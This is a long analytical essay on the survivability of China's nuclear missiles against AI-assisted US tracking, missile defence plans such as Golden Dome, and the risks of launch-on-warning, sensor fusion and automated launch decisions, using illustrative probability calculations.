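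A conventional missile has to land almost exactly on a reinforced silo to have a chance of destroying it. But it could destroy a missile truck in the open, or collapse a tunnel entrance and trap the trucks inside. China could also lose nuclear launchers gradually, without anyone attempting a disarming strike. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have good military reasons to attack DF-26 trucks that carry conventional missiles, and might unknowingly destroy some that carry nuclear ones. After two weeks, China might have many fewer nuclear launchers than it started with.

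Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks light and radar, so hunters have to rely mainly on sound. They can also detect the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, but only from close by. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. An aircraft that flew at 400 kilometres an hour and could detect a submarine anywhere in a strip one kilometre wide would need about a year to search it once, while the submarine kept moving. A hundred such aircraft could do it in under four days, so cheap drones and software to interpret their signals might matter more than one excellent sensor.

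An American attack submarine could avoid searching the open sea by waiting near a Chinese base and following a missile submarine out. This is a serious threat because China has only six missile submarines, and some are in port at any time. If two were on patrol with 24 missiles between them, losing one would mean losing 12. Wang calls the submarines the most survivable part of China's force, while Hui Zhang lists the sea-based part among the force's limitations. Wang is right about missile submarines in general, but Zhang's view seems more accurate for a fleet this small.

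Attacking the command system takes fewer weapons than attacking any of these forces. There are hundreds of launchers but only a few national leaders, submarine radio stations and top command centres. A cyberattack might also disable some of the network without an explosion.

### The New York Times review and the 90-second claim

The best recent account of Chinese fears is a *New York Times* article published on 23 November 2026. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 Chinese civilian and military studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. According to Stanciuc's summary, the main finding is that Chinese military researchers fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing sees AI making it much harder for its missiles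 to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

Some of the studies examine how China could use the same technology, AI, to help its ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past enemy defences. Noude also reports the newspaper's view that fear for its missiles' survival could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

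More than 100 studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but not that those fears are justified. Noude points out that the review doesn't show AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. Military researchers everywhere also have a professional interest in describing serious threats.

The claim that attracted the most attention was the one by two Academy of Military Science researchers that AI could cut American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Very little seems to support the figure. Neither Stanciuc nor Noude reports a test, a calculation or a named American system behind it, and the researchers themselves wrote only that the United States "could" do this. (The figure has nothing to do with the 90 seconds in which China's own satellites can reportedly detect a launch, which Korda describes.)

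The starting figure of 15–30 minutes is also odd, because it matches the flight times of submarine-launched and land-based missiles and so is roughly the time a president would have if the United States were under attack. A president planning a first strike could take weeks to decide. Speed would matter mainly at the end, when American forces had found a missile truck and needed permission to fire before it moved.

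Simple geometry shows how much difference 90 seconds could make. Suppose a satellite spots a truck and then loses it, and the truck drives off at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. Suppose also that a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. These numbers are illustrative.

- With 30 minutes to decide and 30 minutes of missile flight, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. That is about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover it.
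- With 90 seconds to decide and the same flight time, the truck could be up to 16 kilometres away, and the attacker would need about 28 warheads.
- With 90 seconds to decide and a missile that arrives from a nearby submarine in 15 minutes, the attacker would need about eight.

At 28 warheads per truck, attacking all 132 trucks with intercontinental missiles would take about 3,700 warheads, twice as many as the United States has deployed. At eight per truck, it would take about 1,060. The real numbers could be lower, because trucks this heavy need decent roads, or higher, because blast circles leave gaps unless they overlap. Faster decisions and shorter flight times would help an attacker about equally. Tracking the trucks continuously would help far more, since one or two warheads per truck might then be enough.

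### Why the trucks are still hard to find

Keeping a mobile missile launcher in view is the difficult part. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given place in a few minutes, so constant coverage takes a large fleet. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, but they can't detect launchers inside a mountain. China can also use decoys, camouflage and false radio traffic. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's Scud missiles, but a later US Air Force survey found no firm proof that they had destroyed even one mobile launcher.

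Sensors have improved greatly since then, and so has the software that sorts their images. But launchers are so rare that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the software examines 100,000 large vehicles, 132 of which are missile launchers. If it recognises every launcher but also wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged vehicle in nine is a launcher. If a better program wrongly flags only 0.01%, it produces about ten false alarms. AI has been improving quickly enough that a gain of this size is quite possible, so the Chinese fear has some basis.

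A disarming strike also has to destroy nearly every truck at once. If the United States had a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, it would still fail to locate six or seven on average, and its chance of locating all 132 would be about 0.1%.

None of this protects a truck that hasn't left its base. Kristensen and colleagues publish the coordinates of China's missile brigades to four decimal places, or about ten metres. Their list includes a brigade at Shaoyang in Hunan province that operates DF-31AG trucks. The Pentagon surely has a better list. If it attacked by surprise when there was no crisis, it might not have to search for most of the trucks. Their survival depends heavily on whether China gets them out of their garages in time, and its missile force has gone on nuclear alert only once, in 1969.

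### Where Golden Dome stands

Missiles that survive the first strike must still get through American defences. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, meant to stop all missile attacks, including those from China and Russia. The plans have since become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its first stage would concentrate on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders, so Washington is funding a defence against a kind of attack that Beijing also fears.

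The Pentagon aims for Golden Dome to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and to finish the whole system in 2035. The later stage would add newer technologies, possibly including space-based interceptors. Because these would orbit the Earth, only a few would be near China at any moment, so the United States would need a great many. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that no such constellation exists yet. Twelve contractors passed ground tests of components last summer, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

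Money may be as big an obstacle to Golden Dome as physics. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-time money for 2027. Senators who control defence spending criticised that approach and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. The deputy director says she isn't worried, but Guetlein warned in August that the dispute put the programme at risk.

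Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States could not stop a major Chinese attack for the foreseeable future, even if it had the money. It would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, many accompanied by decoys. Lamb and Grego add that the United States has not shown that any of its systems can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

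However, Chinese planners have to plan for firing whatever is left after an American first strike, with damaged communications and perhaps a few missiles at a time, rather than for a full-scale attack. Lamb and Grego call this "a ragged retaliation" and include it among the smaller attacks that some American experts want to defend against. Here too, they expect the current ground-based system to remain unreliable for the next 15 years against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But a silo that China built in 2021 may still be in use in 2050, so Chinese planners can't assume that American defences will stay this weak.

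### How many warheads would arrive?

The expected number of missiles that arrive is *N* · *s* · (1 − *d*), where *N* is the number of launchers, *s* is each launcher's chance of surviving the attack, and *d* is the chance that defences stop a launched missile. With 100 launchers, a 10% chance of survival and defences that stop half of the missiles, the expected number is five (100 × 0.10 × 0.5). If better tracking cuts the chance of survival to 2%, it falls to one.

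The table shows the same calculation for 400 launchers. It also gives the chance that no missile arrives, first if each missile's fate is independent, and then if all the missiles survive or fail together. The figures are illustrative, and *d* = 0.5 assumes much more effective defences than Lamb and Grego would.

| Launchers (*N*) | Chance that each survives (*s*) | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives, if fates are independent | Chance that none arrives, if all survive or fail together |
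|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 100 | 2% | 1 | 37% | 98% |
| 400 | 10% | 20 | Practically zero | 90% |
| 400 | 2% | 4 | 2% | 98% |

If China quadruples its launchers while the United States gets five times better at destroying them, China ends up slightly worse off, with expected arrivals falling from five to four. This explains why Chinese experts can feel less secure while their arsenal is growing, and why they care so much about tracking, because a few percentage points in the survival rate matter more than hundreds of new silos.

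The last column shows why the average can mislead. Five expected arrivals could mean that about five missiles nearly always get through, or that 50 get through one time in ten and none otherwise. Adding launchers helps greatly if missiles fail independently, but hardly at all if they fail together.

Several things could make China's missiles fail together. The United States might break the codes on a communications network and learn where every missile truck was. An attack on Beijing might prevent any order from going out. The United States might also find a way to distinguish one type of decoy from a warhead on radar, which would defeat that decoy on every missile that carried it. According to Korda, the Pentagon says that corruption contributed to malfunctioning lids on China's missile silos. If one dishonest contractor supplied the lids for a whole field, a hundred missiles could survive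 an attack but be unable to launch.

Having several types of launcher protects China's nuclear forces against complete failure better than having more launchers of one type. If the silos, trucks and submarines each had a 90% chance of complete failure, but for unrelated reasons, the chance of all three failing would be 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% for a force of any size that depends on a single type. This assumes that the leaders can still give an order, since losing them would disable all three.

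The two governments would also judge the same odds differently. A Chinese leader who sees a 90% chance of losing everything will feel close to defenceless, while an American president considering the attack would see a 10% chance that 50 nuclear warheads land on American cities, and would have to be reckless to accept it. China's early leaders thought about deterrence roughly as that president would. Hui Zhang cites Mao's remark to the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to wipe out a country the size of West Germany. By that standard, China's forces probably deter a deliberate American first strike today, though Xi may not find this reassuring.

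### Why China is building more

Analysts disagree about how much of China's buildup comes from this fear. Hui Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars seldom use, argues that the force has always depended on which country China's leaders see as their main adversary. In the 1980s China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities, although few of its missiles could reach the United States, then almost an ally. Chinese leaders began to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and they decided on the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. Zhang thinks the main reasons for the buildup were American missile defences and the United States' growing ability to destroy China's weapons, and that future growth will depend heavily on what the United States builds.

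If Zhang's dates are right, the buildup began too early to be a response to today's AI or to Golden Dome, which Trump ordered about nine years later. The worries the *New York Times* reported may explain how far the buildup goes, but not why it began.

Cheng summarises several other explanations. In her summary, Fiona Cunningham agrees that China still wants only to prevent nuclear coercion and be sure of retaliating, and that only the means have changed. The Chinese scholar Li Bin thinks China's capacity to retaliate remains limited and that China is strengthening its nuclear force because it believes American decision-makers are undermining strategic stability. Henrik Hiim, a Norwegian scholar, adds that Washington regards its missile defences as a response to its strategic environment in general, while Beijing assumes they are aimed at China.

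Hiim also studied, with Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, what they call an entangled security dilemma. In a security dilemma, each side's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. The dilemma becomes entangled when conventional and nuclear forces mix, so that a measure meant for a conventional war over Taiwan also looks like a nuclear threat. American officials have sometimes given Beijing reason to worry about nuclear use in such a war. A paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, saying in August that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options".

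Tong Zhao doubts that American weapons fully explain China's nuclear buildup. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report, he questions whether China is still committed to its traditionally limited nuclear aims. According to Cheng, he also argues that the circle around Xi has become more secretive and more focused on loyalty, which has reduced debate and allowed the arsenal to grow quickly. He sees both insecurity and ambition behind this growth. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* also emphasises fear for the regime. It notes that China made its clearest commitment to faster nuclear expansion in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked its political system during the pandemic. On Zhang's account, Xi had settled the size of the force about five years before that, though he could still have decided later to speed up the buildup.

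David Logan and Phillip Saunders think China wants nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, along with more flexible options to deter limited American nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. They add that China might eventually seek as many weapons as the United States if it came to see a large arsenal as part of being a great power. The Pentagon's 2025 report also suggests that China has wider aims, since it describes a Chinese goal of achieving "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, in nuclear and other fields, by 2027.

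These explanations are mostly compatible, and Cheng admits that Xi's reasons are a mystery to outsiders. Fear of losing the ability to strike back probably explains the most, because it accounts for the trucks, the longer-range submarine missiles and the attention to American defences. It explains the silos less well, because a government that cared only about survival might have bought more trucks and tunnels before it built 320 missile silos that satellites can see.

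China's incentive to automate depends on what its leaders want the arsenal for. A leader who fears losing his missiles in a first strike has a reason to make launching them faster, but one who wants a large arsenal for prestige doesn't need a fast command system. A leader preparing for limited nuclear use over Taiwan would need precise control over a few weapons and would have a strong reason to keep a machine from launching the rest.

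### Whether a larger force can afford to wait

A larger force should make leaders more patient, since more weapons would survive an attack, but this depends on which weapons China adds. If all 132 of China's trucks with intercontinental missiles left their bases in time and 30% survived, about 40 would remain. China's leaders could then lose every silo, spend a day finding out what had happened, and still retaliate, so they would have little need for computers to speed up their response by five minutes.

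If China's leaders believed that American AI had cut the trucks' chance of survival to 2%, they would expect about three to survive. They would then have to rely mainly on the silos, but a missile in a targeted silo is dependable only if it launches before the warheads arrive. Every missile China had added to its silos would be one more it had to launch within minutes. The buildup can therefore reduce or increase the pressure to launch quickly, depending on how much the leaders trust their trucks and submarines.

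Launching many missiles at once also takes more staff work than launching a few. Each crew needs a valid order, a target and a launch time, and launches must be timed so that missiles from neighbouring silos don't interfere with each other. China seems to be practising this, as Korda reports that it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024. A larger force gives the military good reason to automate planning and the transmission of orders, even if its leaders feel perfectly safe and never consider automating the decision to launch.

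If only about 34 warheads are on launchers, China can launch few of its weapons at short notice for now. That could change quickly. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate implies that China still has to make about 150 warheads for its new silos, so a large share of the growth they expect will go to the missiles that most need to be launched before an attack destroys them.

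## Does launching on warning leave room for human judgement?

China traditionally planned to retaliate slowly. Because it stored warheads apart from missiles, a counterstrike would have come hours or possibly days after an attack, according to a seminar announcement from Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. An early warning counterstrike has to begin within minutes of the first alarm, while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. Leaders who retaliate a day later know that a nuclear weapon has hit their country, but those who launch on warning can rely only on sensor data and on the officers and software interpreting it.

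### From a textbook to a network of sensors

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook from the Academy of Military Science, allowed for a nuclear counterattack after an enemy had launched but before its warheads exploded. China could not carry out such a counterattack until years later. The passage, which Cheng quotes in translation, limits the option to cases where "the conditions are present", a launch is necessary, and China is "truly ascertaining" that nuclear missiles are on their way.

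The 2020 edition omits the term "early warning counterstrike" but calls for the missile force to keep "a relatively high alert state at ordinary times". Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to launching before impact. A simpler explanation may be that a different institution wrote the text, since Richter and Tom cite the 2020 book as a publication of the National Defense University's press. They also note that this edition treats rapid response as essential and contains very little about false alarms.

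Interest in the idea continued. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering published several papers on how to measure the effectiveness of an early warning counterstrike system. One paper called it a "new form" of active defence.

The government was more guarded in its 2015 defence white paper, which Tong Zhao's *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015) interpreted as a hint that China might be developing an early warning system for its nuclear forces. The Institute of Chinese Studies' *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* later traced the motive to American advances in precision strike, missile defence and surveillance.

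In 2019 Cunningham counted three large warning radars, in Heilongjiang, Fujian and Xinjiang, and wrote that they would not give China much warning. She forecast that warning satellites were about a decade away, based on a RAND study that was already four years old. But China may have had one in orbit by 2019. Cheng lists TJS-2, launched in January 2017, among China's three presumed warning satellites. China says these satellites are for telecommunications.

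### What the Pentagon reported in December 2025

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, published in December 2025, gives the fullest official account of China's early warning counterstrike capability. It concludes that China probably made progress towards the capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade. Its evidence covers every stage from detection to launch.

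Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has five infrared satellites, including two that it probably added in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large phased-array radars detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and can probably confirm the satellites' detections. The Pentagon thinks the missiles in China's 100 or more loaded silos are very likely meant for an early warning counterstrike. It sees the quick succession of launches into western China in December 2024 as a sign that China can fire such missiles rapidly.

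Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, lists the timings among the most significant disclosures in that edition of the Pentagon's report. They deserve some caution because the word "reportedly" suggests that the Pentagon was repeating a claim it had not confirmed. In July 2026, Kristensen and colleagues still could not confirm that the silos were loaded, though China could have loaded them when no commercial satellite was overhead.

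The December 2024 launches are good evidence that China can fire several silo missiles one after another, but launching on warning requires much more. The crews presumably knew the date of the exercise, and nothing in the Pentagon's account indicates that a satellite alert triggered the launches or that national leaders took part.

In a November 2021 drill that came closer to the real situation, an exercise controller told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues, who describe the drill, don't know whether the battalion had a nuclear role. If it did, their account leaves out the most important detail, which is whether the commander already had an order from Beijing.

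Logan and Saunders doubt that China has adopted a launch-on-warning posture yet, but they find that it now has the sensors, ready missiles and command structure for a "rudimentary" version. Kristensen and colleagues are also cautious, and point out that China could use the same equipment to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching on warning.

China's own description of its alert system supports the idea that leaders would adopt a launch-on-warning posture in a crisis. In a report to the April 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the government said that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and raise it on the commission's order when the country is under nuclear threat. Analysts have reconstructed six steps from everyday readiness to launch, ending with a preparatory order and a formal order to fire. A force starting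 from everyday readiness could hardly complete all six in 30 minutes. Unless China keeps some silos permanently ready, its leaders would have to decide to raise the alert well before an attack, and they could take hours or days over that decision.

### A decision clock

IDA, an American defence research institute, divides a US nuclear decision into three steps: assessing the situation, developing and weighing options, and directing the force. The table gives estimates, in minutes, of how long these steps would take in China if its forces were already on high alert. The two scenarios are an attack by land-based intercontinental missiles and one by missiles from a submarine in the western Pacific.

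| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | Standard estimates |
| Satellite alert reaches a command centre | −4 | −4 | Sourced for the land-based missile (Department of War); assumed for the submarine missile |
| Staff assess the alert | −2 | −2 | Assumed |
| Staff reach and brief the leaders | −3 | −3 | Assumed |
| Order reaches the launch crews | −1 | −1 | Partly sourced: a 2013 Chinese documentary that showed a conventional brigade |
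| Missiles launch and climb to safety | −6 | −6 | Partly sourced: derived from an American figure of 1975 |
| **Left for the decision** | **14** | **−1** | Calculated |

The American figure comes from a RAND report that the National Security Archive (2019) published. The report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president decided to launch. The table allots one of those minutes to transmitting the order and six to the launch itself. Chinese missiles and crews may be slower.

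Fourteen minutes is close to the 13 that Soviet leaders would have had by Korobushin's figures. But Chinese leaders would have that long only if everything worked and somebody reached them in three minutes, even at night. If reaching them took ten minutes, they would have seven left. Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes, expects "a couple of minutes of deliberation" at most, an estimate that doesn't require very pessimistic assumptions.

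The 14 minutes also assume that leaders act on the satellites alone. Radar confirmation comes much later, because the Earth blocks a radar in China from detecting a missile rising from Montana. A warhead travelling at about six kilometres a second covers 4,000 kilometres in 11 minutes, so a radar with that range would confirm the attack 11 minutes before impact. Soviet radars could do so 14 minutes before impact. The last moment to order a launch is seven minutes before impact, so leaders who waited for radar would have between four and seven minutes left after confirmation. They could prepare before then, but they couldn't find out whether the attack was real.

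The silos are lost to the submarine missile even if the leader decides instantly. Software that assessed the alert in a few seconds would save two minutes and give him one minute to think. He would lose that minute if the submarine came closer or fired on a flatter path.

Automation can therefore shorten only part of this timeline. It can speed up the assessment and the transmission of the order, which together take three minutes in the table. It can't make a rocket climb much faster or remove the need to wake a sleeping leader before the briefing.

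### How far to trust an alarm

Leaders need those minutes mainly to find out whether the alarm is real. Even a very good sensor leaves a lot of doubt because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose one suspicious signal in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and the sensor detects 99% of real attacks but also raises the alarm for one harmless signal in 1,000. These numbers are invented because there is no record of real nuclear missile attacks to measure.

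Out of 10 million suspicious signals, 1,000 would come from real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms from the harmless signals. Only about 9% of the roughly 11,000 alarms would be real, so a leader who launched on one would most likely be responding to a false alarm.

A second sensor of the same quality that fails for completely unrelated reasons would confirm 980 of the 990 real attacks but repeat only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 99%.

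As with the three reports in the imagined Taiwan crisis, agreement means much less if the sensors tend to go wrong together:

| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Chance that the attack is real when both report it |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| 1 time in 2 | 16% |
| Always | 9% |

A crisis also changes the calculation. If leaders believe that one signal in 100 is a real attack, a single sensor's alarm is 91% likely to be real. That may be reasonable during a war in which the United States has threatened nuclear use. But if leaders have overestimated the danger, they will also overestimate how likely the alarm is to be real, and they won't be able to correct the error in the minutes they have.

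Engineers also have to choose how sensitive to make a detector. The 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings suggests that Chinese engineers might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. If adjusting the detector to catch 99.9% of attacks tripled the false alarms, it would miss one attack in 1,000 instead of ten, but only 3% of its alarms would be real, down from 9%. This would be a sensible trade for a missile defence battery, where a false alarm only wastes an interceptor.

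The Cold War produced several false alarms, with more than one kind of cause. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars, the second kind of sensor needed to check the satellite warning, never detected any missiles.

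The sensors were working properly during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In November 1979 screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted information after it had left the sensors. More satellites and radars would not have prevented either mistake. Officers resolved both by checking the sensors directly and finding that they showed no attack.

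### Two kinds of sensor, or one combined answer

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must independently confirm an attack before a country retaliates. The United States mainly uses infrared satellites and radars. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite but not from a radar. Birds or space debris might trigger one from a radar, but the satellite wouldn't detect a launch because they don't give off the heat of a rocket engine.

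China has both warning satellites and radars. Cheng names five radar sites: Korla in Xinjiang, Pingliang in Gansu, and others in Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Shandong. The Strategic Support Force used to run the radars, and Cheng thinks the Central Military Commission probably supervises the warning system more closely now that the force is gone. Outsiders don't know whether the commission requires the satellites and radars to agree before it will consider a launch.

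Richter and Tom think launching on warning probably doesn't leave room for human judgement. Their main evidence is the Chinese interest in sensor fusion. They acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system running if one fails, and speeds up detection. But someone who receives only the combined result can't easily tell whether the satellites and radars both detected a missile or whether one very strong satellite signal outweighed the lack of any radar detection. The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught the errors because they could still check the sensors separately.

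An officer's room for judgement could depend on what appears on the screen. One display might show "infrared: 5 objects, high confidence; radar: nothing". Another might show "attack probability: 87%". Both could come from the same data. The second is quicker to read, but a Chinese officer in Petrov's position would find it much harder to doubt.

Chinese researchers take false alarms seriously as a technical problem. Richter and Tom cite two studies from the Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. In another paper, three researchers proposed checking a signal against several successive radar scans before treating it as a target. That should help with random noise, which rarely repeats from one scan to the next, but it would do little about a persistent error, such as a corrupted database, because each new scan would go through the same faulty process.

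The evidence that China lacks dual phenomenology is weaker than the evidence that its engineers favor sensor fusion. Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks" the safeguard, but in their conclusion they say that this is difficult to judge with high confidence. A military could fuse data to find missiles faster and still show its commanders the separate readings. The 2013 textbook's condition about "truly ascertaining" an attack also implies some kind of check, though the passage doesn't specify one. Engineering journals are unlikely to describe launch procedures, which China would probably keep secret whatever they were.

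Richter and Tom list three signs that would make them more confident that China has the safeguard:

- Chinese sources show that fused data plays only an advisory role and isn't the basis for nuclear use.
- Chinese engineers develop separate algorithms for each kind of sensor, so that each produces its own assessment of an incoming missile.
- Chinese leaders or political writers discuss the danger of false alarms in early warning more than they do now.

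Few of these signs have been found in Chinese journals or public discussion. The separate algorithms would be the most convincing sign because they would have to be built into the equipment, whereas leaders can discuss false alarms without changing anything.

China could answer this question by describing its procedures. The United States has written instructions for its warning system, and Hayes (2026) summarises one from US Strategic Command that covers how to avoid and manage errors. He thinks nuclear-armed states should share such procedures as a minimum step towards avoiding nuclear war. China could do so without revealing where its radars are weak, for example by saying that two kinds of sensor must agree.

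Better procedures can't fix one weakness of dual phenomenology, which is that satellites may never see cruise missiles and bombers. These give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and don't follow a predictable path. Many can also carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. One Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, that nobody can tell which kind of warhead a Tomahawk cruise missile carries in flight. Richter and Tom conclude that China wants to detect these weapons to shoot them down, and probably not to trigger nuclear retaliation. This confusion is less likely at the new silo fields than at most Chinese bases because, as Kristensen and colleagues note, the fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

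### Does it break the no-first-use pledge?

Chinese officials and military writers disagree about whether launching on warning would break China's no-first-use pledge. The 2013 textbook says it would not, and the Rocket Force university's papers assume the same by defining an early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. On this view, an enemy has used nuclear weapons as soon as it launches them, so China could respond before they land without breaking the pledge.

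Cheng reports that Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said launching on warning would violate no first use and called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua University, came close to the same position in 2024 when he warned that false alarms become more likely as all the major nuclear powers raise their readiness. Richter and Tom think he was indirectly criticising China.

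American officials have drawn a broader conclusion. Admiral Richard told Congress in 2021 that moves such as putting missiles on a launch-on-warning posture "bring into question" China's no-first-use pledge. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine, took him to imply that China would raise its readiness only if it were more willing to use nuclear weapons offensively. That doesn't follow, because a country that fears losing its silo-based missiles has a defensive reason to want to launch them quickly, and the United States can also launch before an attack lands. Cheng's judgement that the posture adds "another caveat" to no first use is more reasonable.

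The textbook's argument works only if the warning is true. If China launched because it mistook sunlight on a cloud for an attack, or conventional missiles for nuclear ones, it would have used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders sincerely believed they were retaliating. Whether the posture is compatible with the pledge therefore depends on how reliable the warning is. A leader who launched at 9% certainty would probably be breaking the pledge, while one who waited for 99% could plausibly claim to be keeping it.

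In its April 2026 report, China promised to strike back if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". Most readers would take this to mean that bombs have exploded, though one could argue that an attack begins at launch. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces. If that is still the private view, officers watching missiles approach a nuclear base would have less reason to worry about whether the warheads are nuclear.

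### Does it need a machine that can decide?

The United States and the Soviet Union both planned for launch on warning without giving the decision to a computer. American officers were discussing it by 1968, when a history of Strategic Air Command suggested that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote it into American war plans despite objections inside the government. The missiles in such a system can ignite automatically once a person gives the order, as China's apparently do.

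China's leaders have several ways to keep the decision for themselves. Cheng suggests they could copy the American model, with more than one source of warning, a single decision-maker, and the option to wait until after the first explosions. She doubts Xi would authorise officers in advance to launch. Waiting is probably the most important option, because it lets a leader ignore a doubtful alarm without giving up retaliation altogether.

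Leaders can also gain time before anyone launches a missile. IDA recommends better "pre-tactical warning", which means noticing signs that an adversary is preparing to act. If Chinese intelligence reported unusual activity at American bases, Xi could move to a bunker with his advisers, open the communication lines and review his options. That would save most of the three minutes for reaching the leaders and some of the two for assessment. But Washington might mistake these preparations for the start of a Chinese attack. Tong Zhao (2025), in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy*, warns that such a posture would increase the pressure on Chinese leaders and could cause them to misinterpret threats.

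A missile fired from a submarine at close range would leave too little time for human judgement. In the timeline above, the alert arrives at minute four and the order has to go out by minute eight to save the silos. People can't assess the alert, reach the leaders and decide in four minutes, but a machine could assess the alert and order a launch in that time. If China were determined to save its silos from such an attack, automated retaliation would give it a military advantage.

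Automating the launch decision would be extremely dangerous. If a Chinese system produced false information as often as NORAD's did, two or three times a year, and each fault had a 1% chance of getting past the computer's checks, the risk of an accidental launch would be about 2.5% a year, or 22% over a decade. That is more than ten times the 0.2% a year used in the earlier comparison of expected losses. A machine with only four minutes might also have to act before radar could confirm the attack.

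The advantage is also narrower than it first appears. An American missile submarine carries roughly 90 warheads, so aiming two at each of the 320 new silos would take about seven submarines, half the American fleet. They would have to fire at nearly the same time from positions close to China. A smaller attack would leave many silos intact. China could also accept that it can't save its silos from submarines and rely on its trucks for retaliation, as long as its leaders believe the trucks would survive.

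Having less time to decide probably threatens collective leadership more than it threatens human control. Three minutes might be enough to reach Xi, but it is hard to see how the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission could both meet, hear the evidence and authorise a launch before the warheads landed. The simplest way to save time would be to let Xi decide alone. This would save more time than better software could and leave the decision with a person, but nobody else would have to agree that the alarm was real.

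## Does military AI competition with the United States speed up automation?

Missile flight times and fear for its silos would push China towards a faster command system even without artificial intelligence. Competition with the United States in military AI could add pressure in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

- American AI could threaten China's missiles, and China could automate its command system in response. The best evidence would be a Chinese order, budget or doctrine that gives this threat as the reason for changing how nuclear command works.
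- China could copy American practice. A Chinese nuclear programme would then follow a similar American one, and its documents would probably refer to it.
- Each country could fear deciding more slowly than the other. Commanders would then compare their own decision times with the other side's and cut steps to keep up.

### What the United States does

American nuclear forces use AI mostly for supporting work. Saalman lists uses, some confirmed and some only likely, in checking communications equipment, maintaining B-52H bombers, testing systems and managing the warhead stockpile. Her categories don't include missile warning. The national laboratories use OpenAI models. The agency that maintains the warheads has a strategy for using AI to find new materials, simulate designs and inspect parts, none of which affects who can order a launch.

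US Strategic Command wants to use more AI in its nuclear systems. General Cotton told Congress in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions. He also asked for data scientists and spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture," which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead.

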